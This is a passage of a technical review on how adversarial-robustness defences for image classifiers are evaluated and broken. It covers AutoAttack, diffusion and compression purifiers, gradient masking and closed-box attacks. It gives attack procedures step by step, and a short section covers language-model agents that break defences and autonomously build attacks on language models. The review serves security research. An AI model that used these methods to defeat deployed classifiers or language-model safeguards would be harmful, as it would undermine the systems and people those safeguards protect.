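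Croce and Hein also adapted the suite to random defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step (EOT) and left out FAB, because it finds adversarial examples so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make them fail. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests. For ME-Net with adversarial training, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, below the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues got with an attack built for that defence. The two teams may have tested different copies of the model, but an attack built for a specific defence is evidently not always stronger than a standard suite.

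### A leaderboard and its entry rules

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others started in 2020, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude defences on which the suite is likely to fail. An entry must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. These three conditions correspond closely to the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that had made the 2018 evaluations unreliable.

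The leaderboard marks entries for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable, and shows a lower accuracy when another attack has found one. Later versions of the AutoAttack code also print warnings, for example when a classifier has zero gradients, when it gives different outputs for the same image, or when Square lowers the accuracy further after the gradient attacks. A tester who sees one of these warnings needs an adaptive attack.

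In the 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 network kept 59.53% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the best L2 network kept 72.91% at a budget of 0.5. By August 2024, the highest accuracy under L∞ attack was about 73% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. These 2024 figures are inferred from the margins by which *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed its own defence beat them.

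### Ballot scanners with zero gradients

Standard attacks can fail on a network even if nobody has tried to defend it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The assumed attacker is a compromised printing company that prints ballots with bubbles that look empty to the voter but that the scanner counts as marked. An open-box attack is realistic because the newest US voting-system guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

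Mahmood and colleagues trained six ordinary classifiers on images of 40 by 50 pixels. On the three convolutional networks, PGD, APGD and a variant of PGD with momentum all failed. Some accuracy remained even when the attacker could change the image without limit, so the attacks were not working properly. They traced this to numerical instability, which made the software compute gradients of exactly zero. They believe all earlier examples of gradient masking came from deliberate defences.

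The DLR loss avoids this kind of failure, but it needs a third-highest logit, and a ballot classifier has only two classes. Dividing by the gap between the two logits would not work, because the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image. Mahmood and colleagues therefore modified the loss for two classes, which made it similar to Carlini and Wagner's and fixed the zero gradients. Square would probably not have been affected, since it needs no gradients, which is a reason to run the whole suite rather than APGD alone.

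The attack also has to work after printing and scanning, which weakened it drastically. Some attacks on some networks still succeeded often enough to change the winner of a close race, where even a 5% success rate can be enough. Mahmood and colleagues attacked common types of network, not the software of any real voting machine.

### A defence that did well under AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been the best known results.

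Their defence feeds the network several copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise and small shifts. It also takes a separate prediction from each of many layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. They combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

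Suppose three layers give these logits, and an attacker has fooled only the third:

| | Frog | Ship | Frog, after subtracting the layer's highest logit | Ship, after the same subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |

The plain averages are 3 for "frog" and 4.3 for "ship", so one very confident layer determines the label. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, which gives the last two columns. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is 0 for both classes here. Finally, it scores each class by the value at a fixed rank across the layers. With the second-highest value, "frog" scores 0 and "ship" scores −1, so the label is correctly "frog". The published code used the third-highest value, from many more layers.

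The rule also affects the gradient. In this example layer 2 determines both final scores, because the frog score is fixed at 0 and the ship score is layer 2's −1. The gradient therefore carries no information about how to change the other two layers. As the attack progresses, another layer's score can move into the chosen rank, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

As further evidence that their defence was robust, Fort and Lakshminarayanan noted that attacks on it with a large budget produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise. They proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, replied that although robust networks often behave this way, the behaviour does not guarantee robustness.

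Zhang and colleagues first applied the test of Zimmermann's group, which plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of the network. The original evaluation passed it on only 60% of images. They then built a stronger attack in stages, using networks they had trained with the defence's published code and 100 test images:

| Attack, L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
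| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a version that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also fine-tune on the real defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Also restart several times, as first published | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Complete attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |

The third row is already a warning, since plain PGD with more steps beat all of AutoAttack. Before restarts were added, replacing CrossMax with an average during the search for adversarial examples improved the attack on CIFAR-10 the most. This idea is similar to BPDA. The defence would not have met RobustBench's rules, because its published code adds random noise to each image.

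### An attack that went over its budget

The near-zero results in the table were wrong. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he could not reproduce them, and traces them to an error in the attack code. Each round of the attack kept its change within 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Over the default 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255.

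The attackers agreed within days and apologised publicly. The corrected version of their paper, now called *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The 14% is higher than the 12.5% first published for the stage before the restarts. This could be chance, with only 100 images, or the error may also have affected fine-tuning. The middle rows of the table are therefore best treated as approximate.

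Fort ran his own attack within the budget on a stronger version of the defence, which combines 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 14%, since the two networks differ. Both results are far below the 48% measured with AutoAttack, so the defence was much weaker than first reported.

Fort also questions whether all of the successful attacks should count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the network labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Most of the audience chose the network's answer. If the change alters what people see, the classifier has not made a mistake. But Fort used only two selected images and gave the audience a short list of possible answers, so the demonstration cannot show how many of the successful attacks changed what people see.

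Anyone can catch an error like the one in this attack by measuring the largest difference between each final image and its original. The error is also a reason to use a fixed suite, because hundreds of people have run and checked the same code, while a new adaptive attack may have been tested only by its designers.

### Can software write the adaptive attack?

A fixed suite saves labour but cannot adapt to a new defence. Language-model agents might eventually save labour and adapt as well. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark by Carlini and colleagues tests whether agents can break 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is below half its clean accuracy.

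This criterion is convenient but strict. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than half its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so even an excellent attack on it would count as a failure. An agent cannot be expected to score 100% on a set of defences that includes genuinely robust ones.

Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which shows where the agents got stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the first version of the study:

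| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

The agent failed on more defences at the first stage, before any attack had begun, than at any other, because many defences modify the image in complicated ways that it could not convert into the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. At the last stage, the agent never found a way to repair an obfuscated gradient, which is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

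Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so cost was not an obstacle. The agents also do not seem to have simply memorised published attacks, since giving them the paper that had broken a defence did not noticeably raise their success rate.

Carlini and colleagues reported higher success rates in the version published at a conference later in 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were almost equal on the simplified defences (79% and 75%). Several agents combined broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

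In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly modified and tested open-box attacks on language models without human help. They could build on every algorithm they had already tried, and some of the attacks they produced outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A tester of image defences could set up the same loop, because accuracy on the changed images gives an automatic score for each new attack, provided that the scoring program also checks that the changes stay within the budget.

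## Diffusion and compression defences with gradients that are hard to compute

A purification defence puts a second model, the purifier, in front of an ordinary classifier to rebuild each image. The rebuilt image is meant to keep the object and lose the attacker's change. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018, worked this way. Later purifiers use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, or compression models, which reduce an image to a short code and reconstruct it. Purification doesn't require retraining the classifier or deciding in advance which attack to defend against. But a tester has to compute gradients through the purifier, and several published results were too high because those gradients were wrong.

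### How DiffPure classifies an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start it from a noisy copy of the input instead. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the input. If x is the attacked image and η is Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

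$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta$$

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 to 1.

2. Run the diffusion model in reverse from t* to 0. For the L∞ test on CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1 and each step covers 0.001, so the run takes 100 steps. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the defence uses this estimate to clean the image slightly, then adds some fresh noise.
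3. Give the cleaned image to the classifier.

With a standard noise schedule, α is about 0.9 at t* = 0.1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale an L∞ budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

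Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and attacked images further apart. But too much noise erases the object, and in their experiments accuracy under attack rose with t* and then fell. The proof covers the noisy images but not the labels they receive after cleaning, so it does not guarantee any level of robust accuracy.

### What an open-box attack costs

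Computing a gradient through DiffPure in the ordinary way requires storing the intermediate results of all 100 steps, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory.

The defence also draws new noise on every run, so the attacker has to average gradients over several runs (EOT). With 20 runs, one PGD step on one image takes 2,000 forward evaluations of the diffusion network, plus the backward passes. Lee and Kim estimated that a test with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step would take almost ten days on one A100 GPU, even if each run needed only 30 evaluations.

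Because this takes so much computation, both teams tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images instead of the full 10,000. Nie and colleagues also used the adjoint method to avoid the memory problem. This method treats the reverse run as a differential equation and solves a second equation to get the gradient. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving both equations are small.

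### DiffPure's accuracy under better gradients

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with 20 draws and reported 70.64% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (89.02% clean) and 78.58% at an L2 budget of 0.5 (91.03% clean). The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture, without extra training data, had 65.24% accuracy under L∞, so DiffPure appeared to be a clear improvement.

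Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in 20 larger steps instead of 100 small ones. With only 20 steps, the attacker can compute gradients through the surrogate in the ordinary way, then test the resulting images on the real defence.

| Attack on DiffPure, 20 draws, 512 images | Gradient | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
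| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 70.64% | 78.58% |
| PGD, 200 steps, Lee and Kim | Adjoint | 74.38% | not reported |
| AutoAttack, 100 steps, Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 63.60% | 81.70% |
| PGD, 200 steps, Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.84% | 79.45% |

Changing only how the gradient was computed lowered accuracy under L∞ PGD by 27.5 percentage points. Coarser surrogates made the attack less effective, leaving accuracy at 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. *ADBM* (2024) later described existing adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient and proposed a new attack based partly on Lee and Kim's work.

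Lee and Kim also tested a version of the defence whose reverse run is deterministic and takes only ten steps, so that exact gradients fit into memory. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The reduced randomness of a shorter run therefore can't fully explain the surrogate's advantage over the adjoint method.

The L2 claim held up in this re-test. Lee and Kim's best L2 attack left the classifier slightly more accurate than the original attack had. This may be partly because the L2 budget allows a much smaller total change than the L∞ budget does.

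Lee and Kim recommend PGD over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. They gave PGD twice as many steps in their comparison, which may explain some of the difference in results. Random noise could also cause errors in AutoAttack's step-size rule, which depends on whether the loss went up.

### Why BPDA missed the weakness

Before DiffPure, developers of purifiers mostly relied on BPDA, which treats the purifier on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. BPDA with 20 draws was a weak attack on DiffPure, leaving 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is reasonable for JPEG compression and simple blurring, which return nearly the same image, but poor for a diffusion purifier, which substantially changes even clean images.

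A weak attack can also lead designers to make a defence worse. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, pulls the cleaned image back towards the input so that it doesn't lose the object. Lee and Kim tested it with two ways of measuring closeness to the input, squared error and a similarity score called SSIM, at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Guidance towards the input | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
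|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under the better attack, the version with the highest clean accuracy is by far the least robust, presumably because the guidance also preserves the attacker's change. Under BPDA, the guidance seems to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

### Gradients that did not match the defence

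An attacker can use checkpointing to get exact gradients without storing every intermediate result. The software saves only the image after each step. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time from the saved image, computes that step's gradient, and discards the intermediate results. This needs roughly the memory of a single step, but runs each step twice.

Several teams had already used checkpointing when Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the existing attacks in *DiffBreak* and reported problems in all earlier implementations. Some software rounded the time values, so the diffusion network received slightly different values on the forward and backward passes. For purifiers with guidance, the code omitted the gradient that reaches the input through the guidance. Some newer purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits this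 gradient has almost no gradient left to use. The DiffHammer attack contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate.

Kassis and colleagues also found that earlier attacks averaged over too few draws, because standard attack software purified the copies one at a time. Their own software purifies them in parallel and uses up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues had chosen 20 because more draws did not lower accuracy further, but they had checked this with adjoint gradients, and averaging removes only the random error in a gradient, not any systematic error.

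With these corrections, AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks, even when Kassis and colleagues scored each image on a single run. This suggests that poor gradients caused at least some of AutoAttack's earlier failures. *DiffAttack* (2023) had attributed such failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness, and had added an extra loss that pushes the intermediate images off course. Kassis and colleagues found that such additions weakened the attack.

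They also proved a theorem about why the standard attack works. The purifier is itself a neural network, and the gradient steers it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. People had treated it as a fixed filter that always returns a natural-looking image. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but not how often it succeeds, so the evidence that diffusion purifiers fail comes from the experiments.

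Their main result is that robust accuracy falls below 17.19%. They used both better gradients and stricter scoring, so this figure can't be compared directly with Lee and Kim's 46.84%.

Papers from 2026 do not share one testing procedure. *NADD* (2026) proposes a new diffusion purifier and still uses Lee and Kim's PGD test with 20 draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers another way to compute exact gradients through long random purifiers, and states that these defences are especially vulnerable to attackers who use exact gradients.

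### Scoring a defence that changes its answer

A random defence can label the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Most early studies purified each finished adversarial image once and counted the result. If the defence mislabels an attacked image in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of counting that image as correct. The average over many images is a fair estimate of single-run accuracy, but with 100 such images it would still vary by about 5 percentage points from one test to the next.

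The defender could instead run the defence 11 times and take the most common label. If all the wrong runs give the same wrong label, the vote is wrong only when at least six runs are, which happens 7.8% of the time. If the defence runs only once per submission, an attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs one success succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%.

| Share of runs that mislabel the image | Wrong on one run | Wrong by majority of 11 | Wrong at least once in 10 |
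|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | under 0.01% | 40.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 75.3% | 99.99% |

Voting helps on images that fail in fewer than half of the runs and hurts on those that fail in more than half. When Lee and Kim added voting, clean accuracy rose by up to 8 points, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same. Kassis and colleagues report that voting gives a partial but meaningful gain against norm-bounded attacks. They then attacked the voting defence with a method adapted from attacks on image watermarks. It shifts neighbouring pixels together and reduced accuracy to about 0%. They contrast this method with norm-bounded attacks, so its result does not belong in a table of accuracies at 8/255.

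The right score depends on how people will use the classifier. DiffHammer counts an attack as successful if the defence fails in any of about ten runs, a score intended for login systems that block users after repeated failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer can retry as often as they like, so they prefer a majority vote as the defence. A tester who counts any failure should score clean images in the same way. As the first row shows, a clean image that fails in 5% of runs will fail at least once in ten runs 40% of the time.

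Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that uses eight rounds of noising and cleaning and a vote over ten runs, and measured its accuracy at 55.82% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested it with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design a new one. Räber's team attacked a weakened version with only nine diffusion steps, using 100 PGD steps at 8/255 on 64 ImageNet images that it had initially labelled correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, but only 14.1% of the images were labelled correctly at every step of the attack. The attack took two days on two A100s, so larger tests would need a lot of computing time.

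### Compression with useless gradients and with useful ones

Räber and colleagues mainly studied compression models, which take much less computation to attack than diffusion purifiers. The models they chose are deterministic, so attacks on them don't need to average over noise. They tested whether the realism of the reconstructions matters. Models trained for low distortion stay close to the original pixel values but can produce blurred images, while models trained for realism produce images that resemble natural photographs, if necessary by inventing details such as the texture of leaves.

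Each compression model feeds its output to the same ImageNet classifier. Hyperprior is designed for low distortion, HiFiC is its more realistic counterpart, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The last column gives accuracy under a version of BPDA in which the attacker trains a separate network to imitate the compression model and uses that network's gradients.

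| Defence | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the defence | BPDA, defence treated as no change | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

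Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. PGD through the whole defence did not lower accuracy, while an oblivious attack on the classifier alone lowered it by 30 points. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, PGD did about equally badly, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. An attacker with a substitute gradient could fool the classifier on nearly every image.

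CRDR behaves differently. Its own gradients give a stronger attack than either substitute at this budget, and accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. At its high-realism setting it kept more accuracy than any other model in the table under the strongest attack on each. But these open-box PGD attacks used only ten steps. On 5,000 images, more steps made a large difference:

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
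|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

At 8/255, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 24.36% after ten steps to 6.46% after 400. It "held up" only in comparison with the low-realism version, since most images were still misclassified. Part of its advantage comes from higher clean accuracy, but it also keeps a larger share of that accuracy under attack (31% compared with 17% at 4/255 after 400 steps).

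Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, rather than gradient masking, explains why these defences are robust, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that raising the realism setting doesn't add to the masking. The loss around attacked images varied about equally at both settings, but about six times as much as for the undefended classifier. At 16/255, attacking with gradients from the trained imitation left 7.98% accuracy, compared with 13.93% using CRDR's own gradients, and Räber and colleagues accept this as a sign of masking. They also argue that CRDR's accuracy at small budgets must be genuine because it fails at large ones. This does not follow, because an attack that works with a large budget can still miss adversarial examples within a small one.

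They leave open whether a better attack would remove the advantage of realism, and they call for new attacks that target realism. They did not test diffusion-based compression, which produces the most realistic images, because it required too much computation. They also did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds.

The same study corrects the group's earlier claim that compressing an image repeatedly makes the defence stronger. With 50 rounds of JPEG, PGD at 8/255 left 67.92% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round. An approximate gradient through a short chain can be more useful to an attacker than an exact one through a long chain. Lee and Kim saw a milder form of this with diffusion, where attacks that used two or three rounds worked best against defences that used three or five.

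JPEG compression is still used as a defence that takes little compute. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it with AI agents that read web pages as images, using 60 web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA. The 95% ranges are wide because there were so few pages, but they do not overlap (28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%).

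If purification removes adversarial changes, it should also help a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues used adjoint gradients and reported that it did. With better gradients, Lee and Kim found that purification lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 69.03% to 58.24%. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 of the top ImageNet models on RobustBench, and it lowered every model's accuracy on clean images and at all three attack budgets. They suggest that compression may discard details that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers have adapted too closely to the kind of noise PGD produces, but they did not test either explanation.

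## Defences tested without access to their parameters

The results for purifiers depended on how well an attacker could compute gradients through them. A closed-box attacker can't compute those gradients and must instead use a surrogate model, the target's confidence scores, or only its labels.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 closed-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They found that studies often make unfair comparisons between attacks that assume different amounts of knowledge. A closed-box success rate therefore needs a fuller description than a PGD success rate.

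### Transfer from a surrogate model

A transfer attack can work because networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, even when their architectures and training sets differ. The attacker does the computation on their own machine and needs to submit each image only once.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, and to craft examples that the surrogate mislabels with high confidence. An example that the surrogate only narrowly mislabels may not fool a target whose decision boundary lies slightly further away. Testers should report the surrogate's architecture, how it was trained, and how much its training data overlap with the target's. Suya and colleagues found no transfer study in which the attacker had plenty of data but little overlap with the target's training data, although an attacker who collects images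 from the internet is probably in that position.

The number of steps also affects how well an attack transfers. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks beyond the usual 40 steps, and one rose from under 20% success to nearly 80%. The attacks fooled the surrogate on every image almost immediately, but success on the target kept climbing, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogate failed would stop too early. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss continued to rise. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot detect that peak. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off and comparing them at equal running time, because one attack may complete twice as many steps per minute as another.

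### Queries answered with scores

An attacker who receives scores can estimate the gradient from them. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a common estimator:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the gap between the two highest scores. The vectors u₁ to u_m are random directions, and μ is a small step. The attacker measures how f changes along each direction and averages the results.

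In the earlier two-pixel example, the score is 3 times the first value plus 4 times the second, so it is 3.5 at (0.5, 0.5). With μ = 0.01, a query in the direction (1, 1) returns 3.57, which gives a slope of 7, and one in the direction (1, −1) returns 3.49, which gives a slope of −1. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (7, 7) and (−1, 1), and their average is (3, 4), the true gradient. The attacker can use it to take an ordinary PGD step.

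Those two directions were enough because the image had two values and the score was linear. Estimating the slope separately for each value of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries per step. Using 50 random directions instead takes 51 queries per step, but the estimate is noisy.

In random search, the attacker sends the classifier a randomly changed image and keeps the change if f falls. Each proposed change takes one query, and the attacker does not need to estimate a gradient. Square, the query attack in AutoAttack, works this way. According to Suya and colleagues, random search tends to do better under a fixed L∞ budget, while gradient estimation does better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change.

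Both methods can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If the target in the example rounded its scores to the nearest half, all three queries would return 3.5 and the estimated gradient would be zero. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that the gradient-free attacks of the time also failed against randomised models.

A tester has to report how many queries the attacker may make per image and how many scores each query returns. In the targeted attacks that Suya and colleagues discuss, success was near-perfect with 10,000 queries when the target returned every class's score, but the best attack that saw only the predicted label succeeded just 20% of the time. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, and their survey found only one attack designed for that setting. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to the same setting. Their version beat the existing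 attack but mostly did worse than a label-only attack. Attacks for this setting are therefore still far from the best possible, since an attacker who sees scores can always ignore them and use a label-only attack.

Some attackers have surrogates as well as queries. An earlier study gave its new attack four surrogates and compared it with Square, which had none. When Suya and colleagues gave Square the same help, by attacking the surrogates first and querying only for images that failed to transfer, the ranking reversed:

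| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| The new attack, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square | 100% | 117 |

### Queries answered with a label

A label-only attacker learns whether the target mislabels an image, but not how close it came to changing its answer. A small change to a correctly labelled image usually returns the same label and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The Boundary Attack, which exposed the MNIST network's weakness in L2, therefore starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary:

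1. Take an image that the target already mislabels, such as a photograph of another class. It may be far from the original.
2. Propose a small random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original about the same, then a small move towards the original.
3. Ask the target for a label. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

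Once the walk reaches the boundary, moves straight towards the original tend to fail, and the sideways moves let the attacker follow the boundary to a closer point. The tester counts the image as misclassified if the final distance from the original is within the budget. Carlini and colleagues report that the attack often finds changes as small as the best open-box attacks do, but needs many more queries. The attack never uses the classifier's scores, so rounding them does not affect it.

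| Attack | The attacker sees | Main cost | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing before the final submission | Surrogates and local computation | Surrogate architecture, training method and data; running time; stopping rule |
| Score-based | Scores for some or all classes | Hundreds or thousands of queries per image | Query limit; number and precision of scores; any surrogates |
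| Label-only | The predicted label | Usually more queries than with scores | Query limit; starting image; any surrogates |

### Transfer attacks on robust networks

Researchers have mostly tested closed-box attacks on undefended networks, often with large budgets. In *RobustBlack* (2024, revised 2026), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy ran these attacks on robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. They counted how often an attack changed the network's answer.

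At first, the surrogates were ordinary networks. Most transfer attacks used a single surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2. Two hybrid attacks, TREMBA and BASES, used four and ten surrogates respectively and also queried the target. LGV is a transfer attack that trains its surrogate further to collect variants of it. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the success rates were 90.1% for LGV, 89.6% for TREMBA and 81.1% for BASES. The table gives success rates against two robust targets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Swin-L, a much larger network whose training also used heavy data augmentation.

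| Attack | Uses | Robust ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Parameters | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square | Scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| LGV | Surrogate only | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that even simple adversarial training stops most current closed-box attacks. But their next experiment shows how much the attacks' low success rates depended on the surrogates. They replaced the single surrogate with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, compared it with an ordinary network of the same architecture, and added a robust Swin-B for the ensemble attacks.

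| Attack and target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST on an undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST on Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES on an undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES on Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

GHOST is a transfer attack that varies the connections inside its surrogate. On average, robust surrogates raised success on robust targets by about 6.4 percentage points and lowered it on the undefended target by 35. Djilani and colleagues compared the networks' gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust targets had gradients more similar in direction to those of robust surrogates, even across very different architectures.

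With Swin-B as a surrogate, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, although Swin-L itself did not change. The original rate therefore reflected a poor choice of surrogate more than the strength of Swin-L. The new rate may be close to the best this attack can do, because Swin-B is a smaller network from the same developers, trained with the same method, but it is still less than half of AutoAttack's success rate.

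Networks that did better under AutoAttack generally also did better under the closed-box attacks. The main exception was a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on the leaderboard, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. Someone choosing a defence for a closed-box setting could miss this vulnerability by looking only at the leaderboard.

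### Comparing closed-box and open-box results

A closed-box attack should never beat a well-made open-box attack on the same images, with the same norm and budget, because an attacker with the parameters can query the target without limit and use it as a perfect surrogate. A published table for a Reed-Muller classifier, discussed later, shows a closed-box attack beating an open-box one under these conditions.

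Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks on each image, because averages can hide a failure of the open-box attack. Suppose an open-box attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, and a query attack fools it on 20, including 15 on which the open-box attack failed. The open-box attack succeeds more often on average, but it missed adversarial examples for at least 15 images, and the classifier's error under attack is at least 45%.

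On average, AutoAttack beats every closed-box attack on the robust networks that Djilani and colleagues tested, so those networks pass the check. Its lead over Square is less informative because AutoAttack includes Square. The size of that lead is still useful, since the open-box attacks in the suite must account for most of the difference between 16% and 44% on the robust ResNet-50.

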